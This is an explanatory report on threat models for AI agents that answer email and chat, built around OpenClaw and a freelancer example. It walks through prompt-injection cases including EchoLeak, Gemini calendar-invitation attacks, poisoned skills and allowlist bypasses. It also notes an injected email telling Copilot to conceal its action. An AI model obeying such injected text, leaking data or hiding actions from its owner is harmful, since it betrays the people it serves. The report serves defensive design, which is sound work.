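# Threat models for AI agents reachable through email and messaging apps

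## Agents that answer messages, and what a threat model must state

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send messages, change files or run commands. Some agents work in a chat window that only one person can open, while others answer email, WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or Discord using their owner's accounts and computer. The owner is the person or team the agent works for. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so strangers can send text to a program that can use the owner's credentials.

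A threat model is a written statement of what a system protects, which attackers it protects against, what those attackers are assumed to be able to do, and which threats are excluded. For a messaging agent, the hard part is deciding which capabilities to assume. An attacker might fake a sender's name, try ten thousand variants of a message, or have malware on the owner's computer before the agent starts. Hardly any design passes if the threat model assumes all of this at once, but if it assumes too little, a design can pass and still fail to protect the owner's files.

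OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines or a rented server. It is a useful case because its maintainers publish a threat model and outside researchers have attacked it since at least January 2026. Suppose a freelance designer uses it. Her agent reads a mailbox that customers write to, takes orders on WhatsApp, is connected to a Slack workspace she shares with a client's staff, and can run commands on her home computer.

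### One message, from arrival to reply

A customer writes to the freelancer on WhatsApp, asking for a new brochure by Friday and a copy of last year's file. The message arrives at the gateway, the program that receives messages from email and chat services, decides which to accept and passes those to the agent. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as a single long-running process that holds the connections to all the chat services. The gateway and the agent's tools run on the host, which here is the freelancer's home computer. Phones and other computers can join the gateway as "nodes" and offer further commands, such as taking a photo, recording the screen or reporting a location.

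The gateway first checks the sender. By default, most chat channels send an unknown person a pairing code and leave the message unprocessed until the owner approves them. Suppose she approved this customer months ago. The gateway then chooses a session, the stored conversation whose history the model will see, discards duplicates, and checks whether the agent is already busy. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, a message that arrives during a run joins that run by default, and all direct chats share one main session, while each group gets its own. With both settings, a second customer's message can enter the run that is handling the first customer's request. According to an OpenClaw security page, however, the command-line set-up gives each sender a separate session unless the owner has chosen otherwise, so the behaviour the freelancer gets depends on how she installed OpenClaw.

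Next the runtime, the code around the model, assembles the text the model will read. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the system prompt: a base prompt, a prompt for the installed skills (downloadable extensions), context files from the workspace, and any settings for that run. The session's history and the new message follow. The runtime also includes quoted and forwarded text, labeled as untrusted.

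The model outputs either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example to search the disk for last year's brochure. The runtime, not the model, executes the call. It checks the arguments against the tool's schema, carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and then the model runs again. The schema check catches a request with a missing file name but not a well-formed request for the wrong customer's file. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer, and each attempt by a model has a default time limit of 48 hours. The gateway then sends the answer to WhatsApp and keeps the transcript on the host.

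OpenClaw's *Security* warns that, by default, an agent with the message tool can write to other conversations and chat services, so an instruction sent on WhatsApp can lead to a post on Slack. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* confirms that commands on the host also run without an approval prompt by default, which the maintainers defend as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. Unless the freelancer tightens these settings, little besides the model's own output determines whether a customer's message leads to a command running on her home computer.

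### Why the model has no reliable line between instructions and data

The model receives all the assembled text as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The system prompt, the customer's order and the contents of an opened file differ only in position, wording and the labels around them.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database engine treat the form's contents purely as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token and has no separate category for instructions. In his example, a job candidate hides a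 sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it, and the tool may do so.

Developers use role tags to mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to a real conversation about gardening, they found that style overrode the tags. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user input.

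The same measurement also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion between roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but the researchers also tested cause. When they reworded one kind of forged text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The classifier needs access to a model's internal states, so the evidence for closed commercial models comes only from their behaviour.

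Models resist many injections. In one of the agent tests by Ye and colleagues, standard attacks succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where they reached 26%. It is unclear why models resist these attacks. A model might refuse because it has identified the text as coming from a web page, in which case new wordings should fail too. It might instead refuse because the request resembles attacks from its training, in which case a new wording may work. The researchers think current defences rest mostly on resemblance, and their results fit that explanation. A designer should therefore expect some hostile text to succeed and measure how often it does.

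Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker sends it to the agent as a message, for example in a WhatsApp chat with the freelancer's agent. It is indirect if the attacker hides it in content that the agent reads while doing other work, such as an email in her mailbox, an attached brief or a web page. Restricting who may message the agent reduces direct injection, but it does not prevent injection through a web page that the agent opens at the owner's request.

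David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into using its privileges for them. In his view, the attacker could do as much damage as if they had been given the agent's tools directly. For the freelancer, those tools are her mailbox, her WhatsApp account and a command line on a machine at home.

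### OpenClaw's five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* identifies five. For each, the table lists the controls and a weakness that the maintainers themselves record.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main controls | Recorded weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
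| Channel access | Messages from chat services to the gateway | Pairing, allowlists, gateway passwords and tokens | Attackers can still fake senders on some channels |
| Session isolation | Accepted messages to one of the agent's conversations | Session keys, tool policies for each agent, transcripts | Anything within a session is open to whoever talks in it |
| Tool execution | The model's requests to the host | Sandbox, or approval of commands; blocks on internal network addresses | Commands reach the host when the sandbox is off |
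| External content | Web pages, emails and automated notifications to the model | Random markers around the text, and a security notice | The model may ignore the notice |
| Supply chain | Skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace | Scanning, review by a language model, a minimum account age of 14 days | Installed skills run with the agent's full privileges |

Ordinary code enforces an allowlist, the list of sender identities whose messages may trigger the agent. It compares an identifier with the list and gives the same answer every time. By contrast, markers around an email only influence the model, which may ignore them. Accordingly, the maintainers rate the remaining risk from direct injection "critical", because their defence detects suspicious text without blocking it, and the risk from indirect injection "high".

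The diagram also looks stronger than the default installation. It shows a Docker sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, as the default at the tool boundary, but sandboxing is opt-in according to OpenClaw's longer security page. Both can be true if Docker is the default sandbox type and sandboxing starts switched off, and wording elsewhere in the threat model supports that reading. Session isolation is also limited. The OpenClaw trust model treats a session key as a routing label that authorises nobody, and by default an unsandboxed agent with tools can read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, which can be a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority to use tools. The freelancer's Slack workspace fits this model poorly because it includes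 a client's staff.

MITRE (2026), the American research organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from the ten days between 25 January and 3 February. They fall on four of the five boundaries:

- A researcher found hundreds of control interfaces open to the public internet, read stored credentials through them and obtained full control of the container in which the agent ran.
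- Researchers published a poisoned skill as a demonstration. They exploited flaws in the marketplace's interface, and the skill showed more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- One click on a malicious link let an attacker's page connect to the local gateway, change the agent's configuration and leave the sandbox.
- Text on a web page caused the model to run a script, which planted lasting instructions in later system prompts.

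Session isolation is the only boundary with no case here. That is weak evidence that it is strong, since an attacker who already controls the host has little need to cross it. MITRE emphasizes the agent's features, which worked as designed but for the wrong person.

### What a threat model has to state

A usable threat model starts with assets, the things whose loss would hurt. The freelancer's assets include her customers' files, the mailbox, the tokens that log the agent into her accounts, the home computer, and her reputation, since the agent writes to customers as her. They also include her money, since each run costs some and OpenClaw's maintainers record no limit on how many messages one sender can submit.

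Next, the threat model lists the entry points, which are all the places where an attacker's text, files or connections can get in. For her these are the mailbox, WhatsApp, Slack, any web page or attachment the agent opens, installed skills, and the gateway's own control connection. People tend to forget the ones they don't think of as messages.

Attacker capabilities are best written as actions, such as "can send email to the mailbox", "can post in the Slack workspace" or "can publish a skill", because designers can plan a defense against a specific action. Labels such as "hacker" or "competitor" are too vague for this, because two people with the same motive may be able to do different things. A threat model also needs to give a reason for each exclusion, meaning each capability the design isn't meant to defend against. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework*, an earlier edition of its threat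 model, declared nothing out of scope. Later editions refer readers to a separate list of findings that the project won't treat as vulnerabilities.

The security claim follows from these parts and is a statement that could turn out to be false. For the freelancer, it might be that someone who can write to the mailbox and the WhatsApp number, but can't run code on the home computer, can't make the agent run commands there or send one customer's files to another customer. On the default settings, a single successful injection is enough to make this claim false.

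She could try to repair it with a better model, but then the claim would depend on the component least able to support it. The OpenClaw trust model avoids this by recommending deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assuming that someone can manipulate the model. David C relays a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's information drops to that party's privileges. Under this rule, the part of the agent that reads customers' mail would have no command-line access. Her claim about commands could then hold even when an injection succeeds, as long as nothing that part writes can steer another part that does have command-line access.

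### Three questions for every capability

Writers of threat models can exclude whatever their design handles badly. Three questions help readers notice this, and they apply both to the capabilities a threat model assumes and to those it leaves out.

1. Is it cheap for likely attackers?
2. Can the design change the outcome?
3. Can an attacker reach it from a capability already granted?

Whether an attacker would use a capability depends on the effort and risk involved and on the value of the target. Emailing the freelancer takes almost no effort, and the attacker can send the same text to thousands of other agents. A burglary takes time and carries risk, and it reaches only one victim. A capability that takes little effort belongs in the threat model even if each attempt usually fails, because the attacker can repeat it. One that takes more effort or risk may still belong there if the owner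 is a valuable enough target, so a threat model for a freelancer may not hold for a law firm.

An assumption about what an attacker can do is useful in a threat model if it can change the design. Against hostile email, a sandbox or an approval step changes what a successful injection can do. The gateway can enforce little against someone who can already edit its configuration, so OpenClaw's documentation treats that person as a trusted operator. If assuming a capability wouldn't change the design, it is fair to leave that capability out of the security claim, but the owner should still know that the loss can happen and plan for recovery.

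Exclusions most often fail on reach. OSV's vulnerability record *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a real case. OpenClaw had a tool that let the model change the gateway's configuration, except for settings on a hand-maintained list. As the configuration grew, the list became incomplete. Injected text could then cause a model with access to the tool to make lasting changes to settings for command execution, networking and credential forwarding. A threat model that assumed the attacker could supply text but excluded configuration changes would have been wrong, because the text could lead to those changes. The longer OpenClaw security page describes the opposite rule, under which the agent can change only a short list of permitted settings, so new settings are protected by default.

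If an attacker can reach an excluded capability from a granted one, the exclusion fails regardless of the other answers, and the designer must either block the path or include the capability in the threat model. If there is no such path, the designer should still include any capability that is easy for an attacker to obtain and that the design can defend against. The decision is harder when a capability is easy to obtain but the design can do little about it, or when it is hard to obtain but a small design change would defeat it. In those cases, the owner has to weigh the effort and expense of the defence against the value of what she would lose without it.

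## Channels: how an attacker's text reaches the agent

A channel is any route by which text or files written by someone else reach the model. Owners tend to undercount channels because they count only the apps they have connected. The freelancer has connected WhatsApp, Slack and a mailbox, but one email in that mailbox can contain a quoted reply from a printer she has never met, a PDF that a customer's intern made, and a link to a page that anyone can edit. It is more reliable to start from the text the model receives and work backwards to everyone who could have written it.

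### Tracing the input back to its writers

The designer traces each part of the model's input, from the system prompt to tool call results, by asking where the text came from and who can put text there. The designer keeps asking until the answer is either the owner or someone outside the owner's control.

Suppose the freelancer asks the agent to find last year's brochure, and the tool returns an attachment that a customer sent her and she saved to her home computer. The file looks like her own data because it is on her disk. A search of her disk is therefore a channel through which customers' text can reach the agent.

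Knowing which service carried a text doesn't establish who wrote it. A mail service can report through its API that a message failed to arrive, and a stranger can send an email that imitates such a report. Both reach the agent from the mailbox, but the owner can rely only on the one written by the service. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a paper on attacks against email agents, treats the service's own report as trusted evidence and the same claim inside an email as unverified content.

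An attacker can also put text in short fields such as a subject line, event title, file name or sender's display name. The agent reads these even when it only lists what has arrived. OpenClaw stores each Telegram message with a header containing the sender's name and handle, according to the forensic study *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

According to the same study, one section of OpenClaw's configuration file lists every chat service, whether it is switched on and which access policy applies to it. That section is a good place to begin an inventory, and it covers the people who can message the agent directly. It doesn't cover what the agent's tools fetch, so the designer also has to check the tools, the automated notifications and the folders the agent can read.

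### The channels compared

The table below applies to an agent like the freelancer's, with OpenClaw's default pairing for direct messages and access to mail, a calendar and the web. A webhook is an automatic request that one online service sends to another when something happens, such as a new order in a web shop. The last column includes indirect replies, because an attacker who can see the result of one attempt can improve the next.

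| Channel | Who can write | Cost to a stranger | Does the owner see the text? | Does the agent act unasked? | Does the attacker get a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Admitted senders | One message, plus getting the owner's approval | If she reads the chat | Yes | Yes, in the chat |
| Group chat | Members, within the group's policy | Joining the group | Usually | Often only when someone mentions it | Yes, in front of the group |
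| Email body and headers | Anyone with the address | Almost nothing | Perhaps only as the agent's summary | Only if new mail starts a run | If the agent can send mail, or through a leak |
| Attachment | The sender, and anyone who edited the file earlier | Almost nothing | If she opens it | When it opens the file for a task | As for email |
| Quoted reply or thread history | Anyone who posted earlier in the thread | One earlier post | If she scrolls back | No, an admitted sender has to call it | If the attacker can read the thread |
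| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the address, subject to calendar settings | Almost nothing | Usually the title, less often the description | Usually when she asks about her schedule | Rarely, though a new event can carry data out |
| Link the agent opens | Whoever runs the page or can post on it | A web page or a comment, plus a reason to visit | Rarely | During a task that leads there | The page's server records each request |
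| Link the owner clicks, with a prompt in its address | Anyone who can get a link to her | One message and one click | The link, seldom the prompt | Yes, on the click, if the assistant accepts such prompts | Through a leak |
| Webhook | The sending service, and anyone whose text it passes on | One form entry or order | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Another agent | Its owner, and anyone whose text has steered it | One successful injection elsewhere | Rarely | If its messages start runs | Through the other agent |

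Email and calendar invitations are the easiest channels for an attacker to use, since the attacker needs only an address and nobody has to approve the message or invitation. A direct message is harder to get in, but it lets the attacker choose when the agent runs and get its answer straight back.

A stranger rejected by an OpenClaw agent still learns that a program runs the account, because the gateway replies with a pairing code. OpenClaw's threat model covers such probing and rates the remaining risk low, because knowing that an agent exists is of limited value on its own. That seems right for a single target, but this knowledge would be more useful to someone choosing whom to attack among thousands of phone numbers.

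Whether the agent acts unasked depends largely on how the owner sets it up. An agent may read a mailbox only on request, but if the owner adds a hook, OpenClaw's mechanism for automated notifications, each new email can start a run. The attacker then decides when the agent reads the text. OpenClaw's security page tells owners to treat everything a hook delivers as untrusted, even from a system they control, because mail and documents passing through that system can contain an attacker's text. OpenClaw also has switches that remove the protective wrapping from hook content, Gmail content and scheduled jobs. The maintainers advise leaving these switches off except for brief, isolated debugging.

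The "who can write" column also holds only if the code connecting each service works properly. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 35 security advisories about OpenClaw's code for connecting to 15 messaging services. Ten concerned webhooks whose sender OpenClaw failed to authenticate properly, so an address meant for one service sometimes accepted text from other senders. Another 12 concerned connections that leaked credentials or let injected content through. The remaining 13 involved bypassed allowlists, which the next section covers under forged senders. The advisories include only flaws that people found and reported, and they don't show how often attackers used them.

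### Who can start a run, and whose text the model sees

OpenClaw separates two permissions that owners easily confuse. Trigger authorisation determines who can make the agent run. The gateway enforces it through direct-message and group policies, allowlists and, in some groups, a requirement that the message mention the agent. Context visibility determines which extra text accompanies the message: the message it replies to, quoted passages, earlier posts in the thread and details of forwarded messages.

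The freelancer's Slack allowlist might contain herself and the client's project manager. If a contractor who isn't on the list posts a message in a thread in the same workspace, the gateway doesn't start a run. If the project manager later mentions the agent in that thread and asks for a summary, the gateway starts a run because she is on the list. The `contextVisibility` setting, which has three values, determines how much of the contractor's message reaches the model.

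- `all`, the default, keeps the supplementary text as received, so the model reads the contractor's message.
- `allowlist` keeps only supplementary text from senders who pass the active allowlist checks, so the contractor's message drops out.
- `allowlist_quote` works like `allowlist` but keeps one message that the sender explicitly quotes. If the project manager quotes the contractor, the model reads him after all.

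The strict setting makes the agent less useful, because a summary of a thread with half the speakers missing can mislead the person who asked for it. Owners can choose a value for each channel or room, so the freelancer could keep `all` in her own private chat and use `allowlist` wherever the client's people post. The filter checks only the sender, so if the project manager copies the contractor's words into her own message, the filter treats them as hers.

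The allowlist still limits the contractor in one way, because the gateway runs slash commands (typed instructions to the software itself) only for authorised senders. An empty allowlist, or one containing a wildcard, effectively opens those commands to everyone in the channel. Replying to one of the agent's messages counts as mentioning it, but doesn't let an unlisted sender bypass a group's sender allowlist.

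OpenClaw's maintainers don't consider the default a vulnerability. If a report shows only that the model can see text from someone outside the allowlist, they classify it as a suggestion for hardening. They treat a report as a security flaw only if it demonstrates a bypass of a documented boundary. OpenClaw therefore won't issue a fix for owners who mistakenly assume that only text from people on the allowlist reaches the model.

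### Why an allowlist of one person isn't enough

Even if the freelancer removed every customer and colleague from her allowlists, leaving only herself, a stranger's text could still reach the model. When she asks the agent each morning whether anything in the mailbox is urgent, the gateway correctly identifies her as the owner and starts the run. The agent then opens a stranger's email and adds its text to the model's input.

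OpenClaw's documentation lists search results, web pages, emails, documents, attachments, and pasted logs or code as possible carriers of prompt injection, even when only the owner can message the agent. Pasted text is easy to overlook because the owner sends it herself, but someone else may have written it, as with an error message copied from a website.

A one-person allowlist is still worth having. It denies an attacker chat replies and the ability to start runs by direct message. It also stops a customer from asking for another customer's file, which requires no injection. But it only controls who can start a run, and an attacker's text in her mailbox can reach the agent without starting one.

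For the remaining channels, the maintainers suggest having a reader agent with few or no tools summarize untrusted content for the main agent. They also recommend keeping web search and browsing away from agents with powerful tools unless the work needs them. The summary is itself a channel into the main agent, and anyone who can get text to the reader agent can influence it.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

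Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. It retrieves material relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, showed that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later analysed the attack using Aim Labs' account.

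The attacker only had to be able to email an employee of the target organisation, and needed no account there or access to Copilot. The email was assumed to pass spam filters because it contained ordinary text and no malicious attachment. The employee had to have Copilot enabled, with its usual access to their mail and files, and use it at least occasionally.

Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click anything in the email. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, so the attacker controlled the text but not when the model would read it.

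Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the hidden instructions made it put sensitive data in the address of an image in its answer. The app displaying the answer fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server. The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A classifier for prompt injection missed the email because it read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter that removed outside links missed a less common link format. A rule restricting where images could come from allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch outside pages on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

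In Copilot's case, the app around the model opened a reply path by loading an image, so a designer who checked only the agent's tools would have wrongly written "no" in the "reply" column.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The company and Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a stranger's email could defeat a large vendor's layered defences, but it doesn't show how often criminals try. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing the link and image formats used in the attack from outside content. The patches reportedly also added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's input in some situations. Those options close the channel itself, but Copilot's answers then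 leave out what a company's own customers wrote.

Later flaws relied on the same channel where it stayed open. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (March 2026), a vulnerability record, describes CVE-2026-26133, a flaw that could let hidden instructions in emails or files manipulate Copilot's summaries and so lead users into phishing. Exploiting it also required some action by the user.

Another attack on Copilot placed its prompt in the address of a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis combined this prompt with two ordinary web bugs to extract emails, meeting details, files and login codes after a victim clicked the one crafted link. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain. Microsoft labelled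 the flaw critical but scored its severity at 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

Varonis then found another crafted-link flaw, which affected the personal version of Copilot as well, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026. This account comes from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), so the details deserve some caution. In both cases the attacker's text did not pass through the mailbox search that EchoLeak relied on, so an inventory of only the material Copilot retrieves would have missed it.

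### Calendar invitations to Google's Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) tests the Gemini assistants on the web and on phones, along with Google Assistant. It assumes an attacker who knows the victim's email address, owns a laptop and has no expertise in attacking machine-learning models. The attacker puts the hostile text in the title of an invitation, the subject of an email or the file name of a shared document, then sends it to the victim.

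An invitation reaches the calendar only if the victim's settings allow it. Google lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. The researchers argue that most people probably keep the default, though they didn't measure this. They also note that the known-senders setting doesn't stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may have the strongest reasons to find out where someone is.

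The victim then has to ask Gemini about upcoming events or recent emails. Many of the attacks needed one more ordinary remark, such as thanking the assistant. Nassi and his colleagues call this "1/2-click" because such everyday use could reasonably count as either one click or none. The label is more accurate than "zero-click" and would also fit EchoLeak.

The second remark mattered because of how Google had built the assistant. A central model, the orchestrator, passes tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and phone functions. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, and each agent keeps its working text private. These limits should prevent a calendar entry from operating a boiler, but the calendar agent returned its output, including the attacker's title, to the orchestrator. When the user's next remark arrived, the orchestrator followed the planted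 instruction and started the smart-home agent, which Google's rule allowed it to do.

In tests on their own accounts, the researchers deleted calendar events, opened a window, switched on a boiler and lights, and located the user through the web browser. They also streamed the user's video over Zoom and sent meeting titles and an email's subject to an outside server. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. The paper describes 14 attack scenarios, but the evidence for them is uneven. One scenario, in which disinformation is planted in long-term memory, comes from an earlier blog post, and the paper presents phishing and a self-spreading email largely as extensions of attacks the researchers ran. The researchers rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse on a scale they adapted from car security.

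The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. By June, Google said it had added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. The researchers also proposed a set of defences, which they estimated would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They based this estimate on their judgement of how much harder an attack would become, and didn't test it against new attacks.

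On 19 January 2026, seven months after Google's statement, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that another company, Miggo Security, had attacked Gemini through the same channel by placing instructions in an invitation's description. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini could summarise private meetings and write the summary into a new event, which delivered the data to the attacker (Dataconomy, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says that the attack needed no user interaction, but the victim did have to ask Gemini about their schedule. Miggo's head of research said the method worked despite the changes Google made after the earlier study, according to Android Authority, and Google has since added further protections.

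Google and Microsoft fixed the specific attacks that researchers showed them, but neither could stop its assistant from reading invitations or emails without making it less useful. A threat model should therefore assume that an attacker can put text into the assistant's input through a connected mailbox or calendar, even if the vendor has patched every published example.

### How many people have connected their accounts

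There seems to be no public count of people who have let an agent read their email or answer their messages, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence. The best survey evidence is a poll of 2,021 American adults that Ipsos ran for the research organisation Epoch AI from 3 to 6 March 2026. About half had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, 2026). Of those users, 27% had at some point used AI inside another app, such as Copilot in Word or Gemini in Gmail, and 9% had used a system that completed tasks autonomously.

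That is roughly one American adult in seven for AI inside another app and one in twenty for autonomous agents. Neither figure measures how many people have connected their accounts to AI. Someone who uses Copilot to rewrite a paragraph in Word counts towards the first figure even if Copilot can't read their email, and an autonomous agent may only browse the web. The survey also found that 15% of adults had access to a paid Copilot subscription, two-thirds of them through an employer or school. This gives some idea of how many people might have an assistant available alongside their work email, whether or not they use it. Epoch AI began a monthly version of the survey in October 2026, described in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), but changed several questions, which makes comparisons with March harder.

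*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, cites other sources reporting that OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users and more than 500,000 running instances as of April 2026. It also reports that about 500,000 instances were reachable from the internet in late March. That would mean nearly every running instance was exposed, even though the gateway accepts only local connections by default. The two counts probably measure different things, and both are safer to treat as orders of magnitude.

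Demand may grow well beyond this. In a YouGov poll, 28% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without human oversight, though people often do less than they tell pollsters they would.

Although these numbers are uncertain, they are enough to show that an attacker can afford to email many people without knowing which of them run agents. If only one recipient in a thousand had an agent reading the mailbox, 100,000 emails would still reach a hundred agents. The other recipients would see an odd message and could delete it.

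### The freelancer's channels

The security claim sketched earlier for the freelancer covered an attacker who can write to her mailbox or her WhatsApp number. An attacker's text can also reach the agent through other channels, some of which exist only if she turns on a particular feature.

- WhatsApp chats. Customers she has approved can start a run whenever they like and read the answer. They can also forward text from people she has never approved.
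- The mailbox. Anyone with the address can write the subject, the body, the display name and the attachments, and a genuine customer's email may quote several strangers. The agent reads this when she asks about her mail, or immediately if she lets new mail start a run.
- The Slack workspace. People on her allowlist can call the agent. On the default setting, everyone else who posted in the thread can also put text in front of the model.
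- Web pages and shared documents. Customers send links to briefs and reference sites, and each page's owner, along with anyone who can comment there, can write to the agent when it opens the link.
- Prompts in links that she clicks herself, if any assistant she uses accepts a prompt from a web address.
- Files on the home computer. Her folders contain years of customers' attachments, which the agent reads when it searches for old work.
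- Calendar invitations, if she connects her calendar. Strangers may be able to add entries, depending on her settings.
- Webhooks, if she links an order form or a payment service. Whatever a buyer types into the form then reaches the agent without passing through her allowlist.
- Other people's agents. A customer may have one answering WhatsApp, and the client's staff may add one to Slack. Anyone who can steer those agents can write to hers, which becomes more serious once agents pass instructions to one another.
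- Skills and saved notes. The model reads the instructions in every skill she installs and any notes it has kept from earlier sessions, so the authors of those skills, and anyone whose text ended up in the notes, belong on the list too.

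## Sender identity: what an accepted message proves

When a WhatsApp message reaches the freelancer's agent, the gateway has checked that the sending account is on its list. Suppose the account belongs to Maria, who runs a small food company and has ordered brochures for years. The message asks the agent to send her print files to a new email address. The agent is right to comply only if four things are true.

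- Account: the message came from Maria's account and not from one that resembles it.
- Ownership: the account belongs to Maria.
- Authorship: Maria wrote the message herself.
- Authority: Maria may ask for this action.

The gateway can reliably check which account sent a message by comparing identifiers. The freelancer judges who owns the account only once, when she approves it, and the gateway relies on that judgement from then on. The gateway has no direct evidence of who wrote a message, because a thief logged in as Maria sends messages that look the same as hers. The freelancer decides what authority each sender has. She might let Maria have her own print files but not another customer's price list.

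### How OpenClaw admits a sender

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages, which the owner can set for each chat service.

- `pairing`, the default, admits an unknown person once the owner approves their code.
- `allowlist` blocks unknown people without sending a code.
- `open` accepts anyone, but only if the owner also adds a wildcard to the allowlist.
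- `disabled` ignores all direct messages.

Under the default policy, Maria's first message produces an eight-character code. She gives the code to the freelancer, who enters it in an approval command. The gateway then saves her account to a file, which it merges with the allowlist, and processes her later messages without further approval.

The code expires after an hour, and further messages from Maria don't produce new codes in the meantime. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the gateway holds at most three pending requests per channel and ignores others until one expires or the owner approves it. Someone with three spare accounts could probably keep the queue full and stop new customers from getting a code, which would cause delays for the freelancer but no loss of data.

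Each code has eight characters drawn from a set of 32 letters and digits, which excludes easily confused ones such as 0 and O. That gives about a trillion possible codes (32⁸), but guessing one wouldn't help a stranger because only the owner can approve it. A stranger would do better to request a code in the normal way and persuade the owner that it is Maria's, perhaps by claiming to have a new phone.

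OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk from intercepted codes as medium and recommends having the codes expire sooner and adding a confirmation step. Devices that join as nodes already have only five minutes. But a shorter window does little against a persuasive story. Calling the number on one of Maria's old invoices and asking her to read out the code would help the freelancer more. Approval would then show that whoever answers that number also controls the new account, whereas approving a request because the name looks right shows nothing about who owns the account.

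The approval also stays in effect after the code expires. If Maria gives up her phone number and the carrier later reassigns it, the new holder may inherit her place on the list, so the freelancer should remove customers she no longer works with.

### Names that strangers can copy

An allowlist is reliable only if it identifies senders by something they can't change. Chat services usually give each account a permanent identifier, often a long number, alongside a username or display name that the user can edit. Security advisories from 2026 describe OpenClaw checking the editable name against its allowlist on four services.

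On Telegram, the allowlist could identify a sender by username, which someone else can take over once its holder gives it up. NVD's *CVE-2026-28480* describes how an attacker with a recycled username could get past the allowlist in versions before 2026.2.14. According to GCVE's *GHSA-MJ5R-HH7J-4GXF* (2026), the fixed version accepts only numeric Telegram identifiers.

The Discord flaw was easier to exploit than the Telegram one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) records that before version 2026.5.7, anyone with a Discord account could get access meant for someone else by changing their display name to match an allowlist entry. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) describes the same flaw for Slack, and Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes it for Matrix, another chat network. The severity scores are consistent with the difference in effort, at 6.9 out of 10 for Telegram and 8.6 for both Discord and Slack.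 These records show that the flaws existed, but not that anyone used them in an attack.

Updating doesn't fully solve the problem, because OpenClaw has a setting called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` for Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams and several other services. The maintainers advise leaving it off, but an owner may be tempted to turn it on because a list of names is easier to read than a list of numbers.

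Name matching was only one of several problems. The study of OpenClaw's advisories mentioned earlier reports 13 allowlist bypasses in the code for messaging services. In one case in GitLab's advisory database, an owner who opened Slack direct messages to everyone also let every sender run privileged slash commands. In another, from OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), a program connected to the gateway with limited rights could change the allowlist, which should have required administrator rights. A threat model should therefore record who can edit the allowlist as well as who is on it.

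### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

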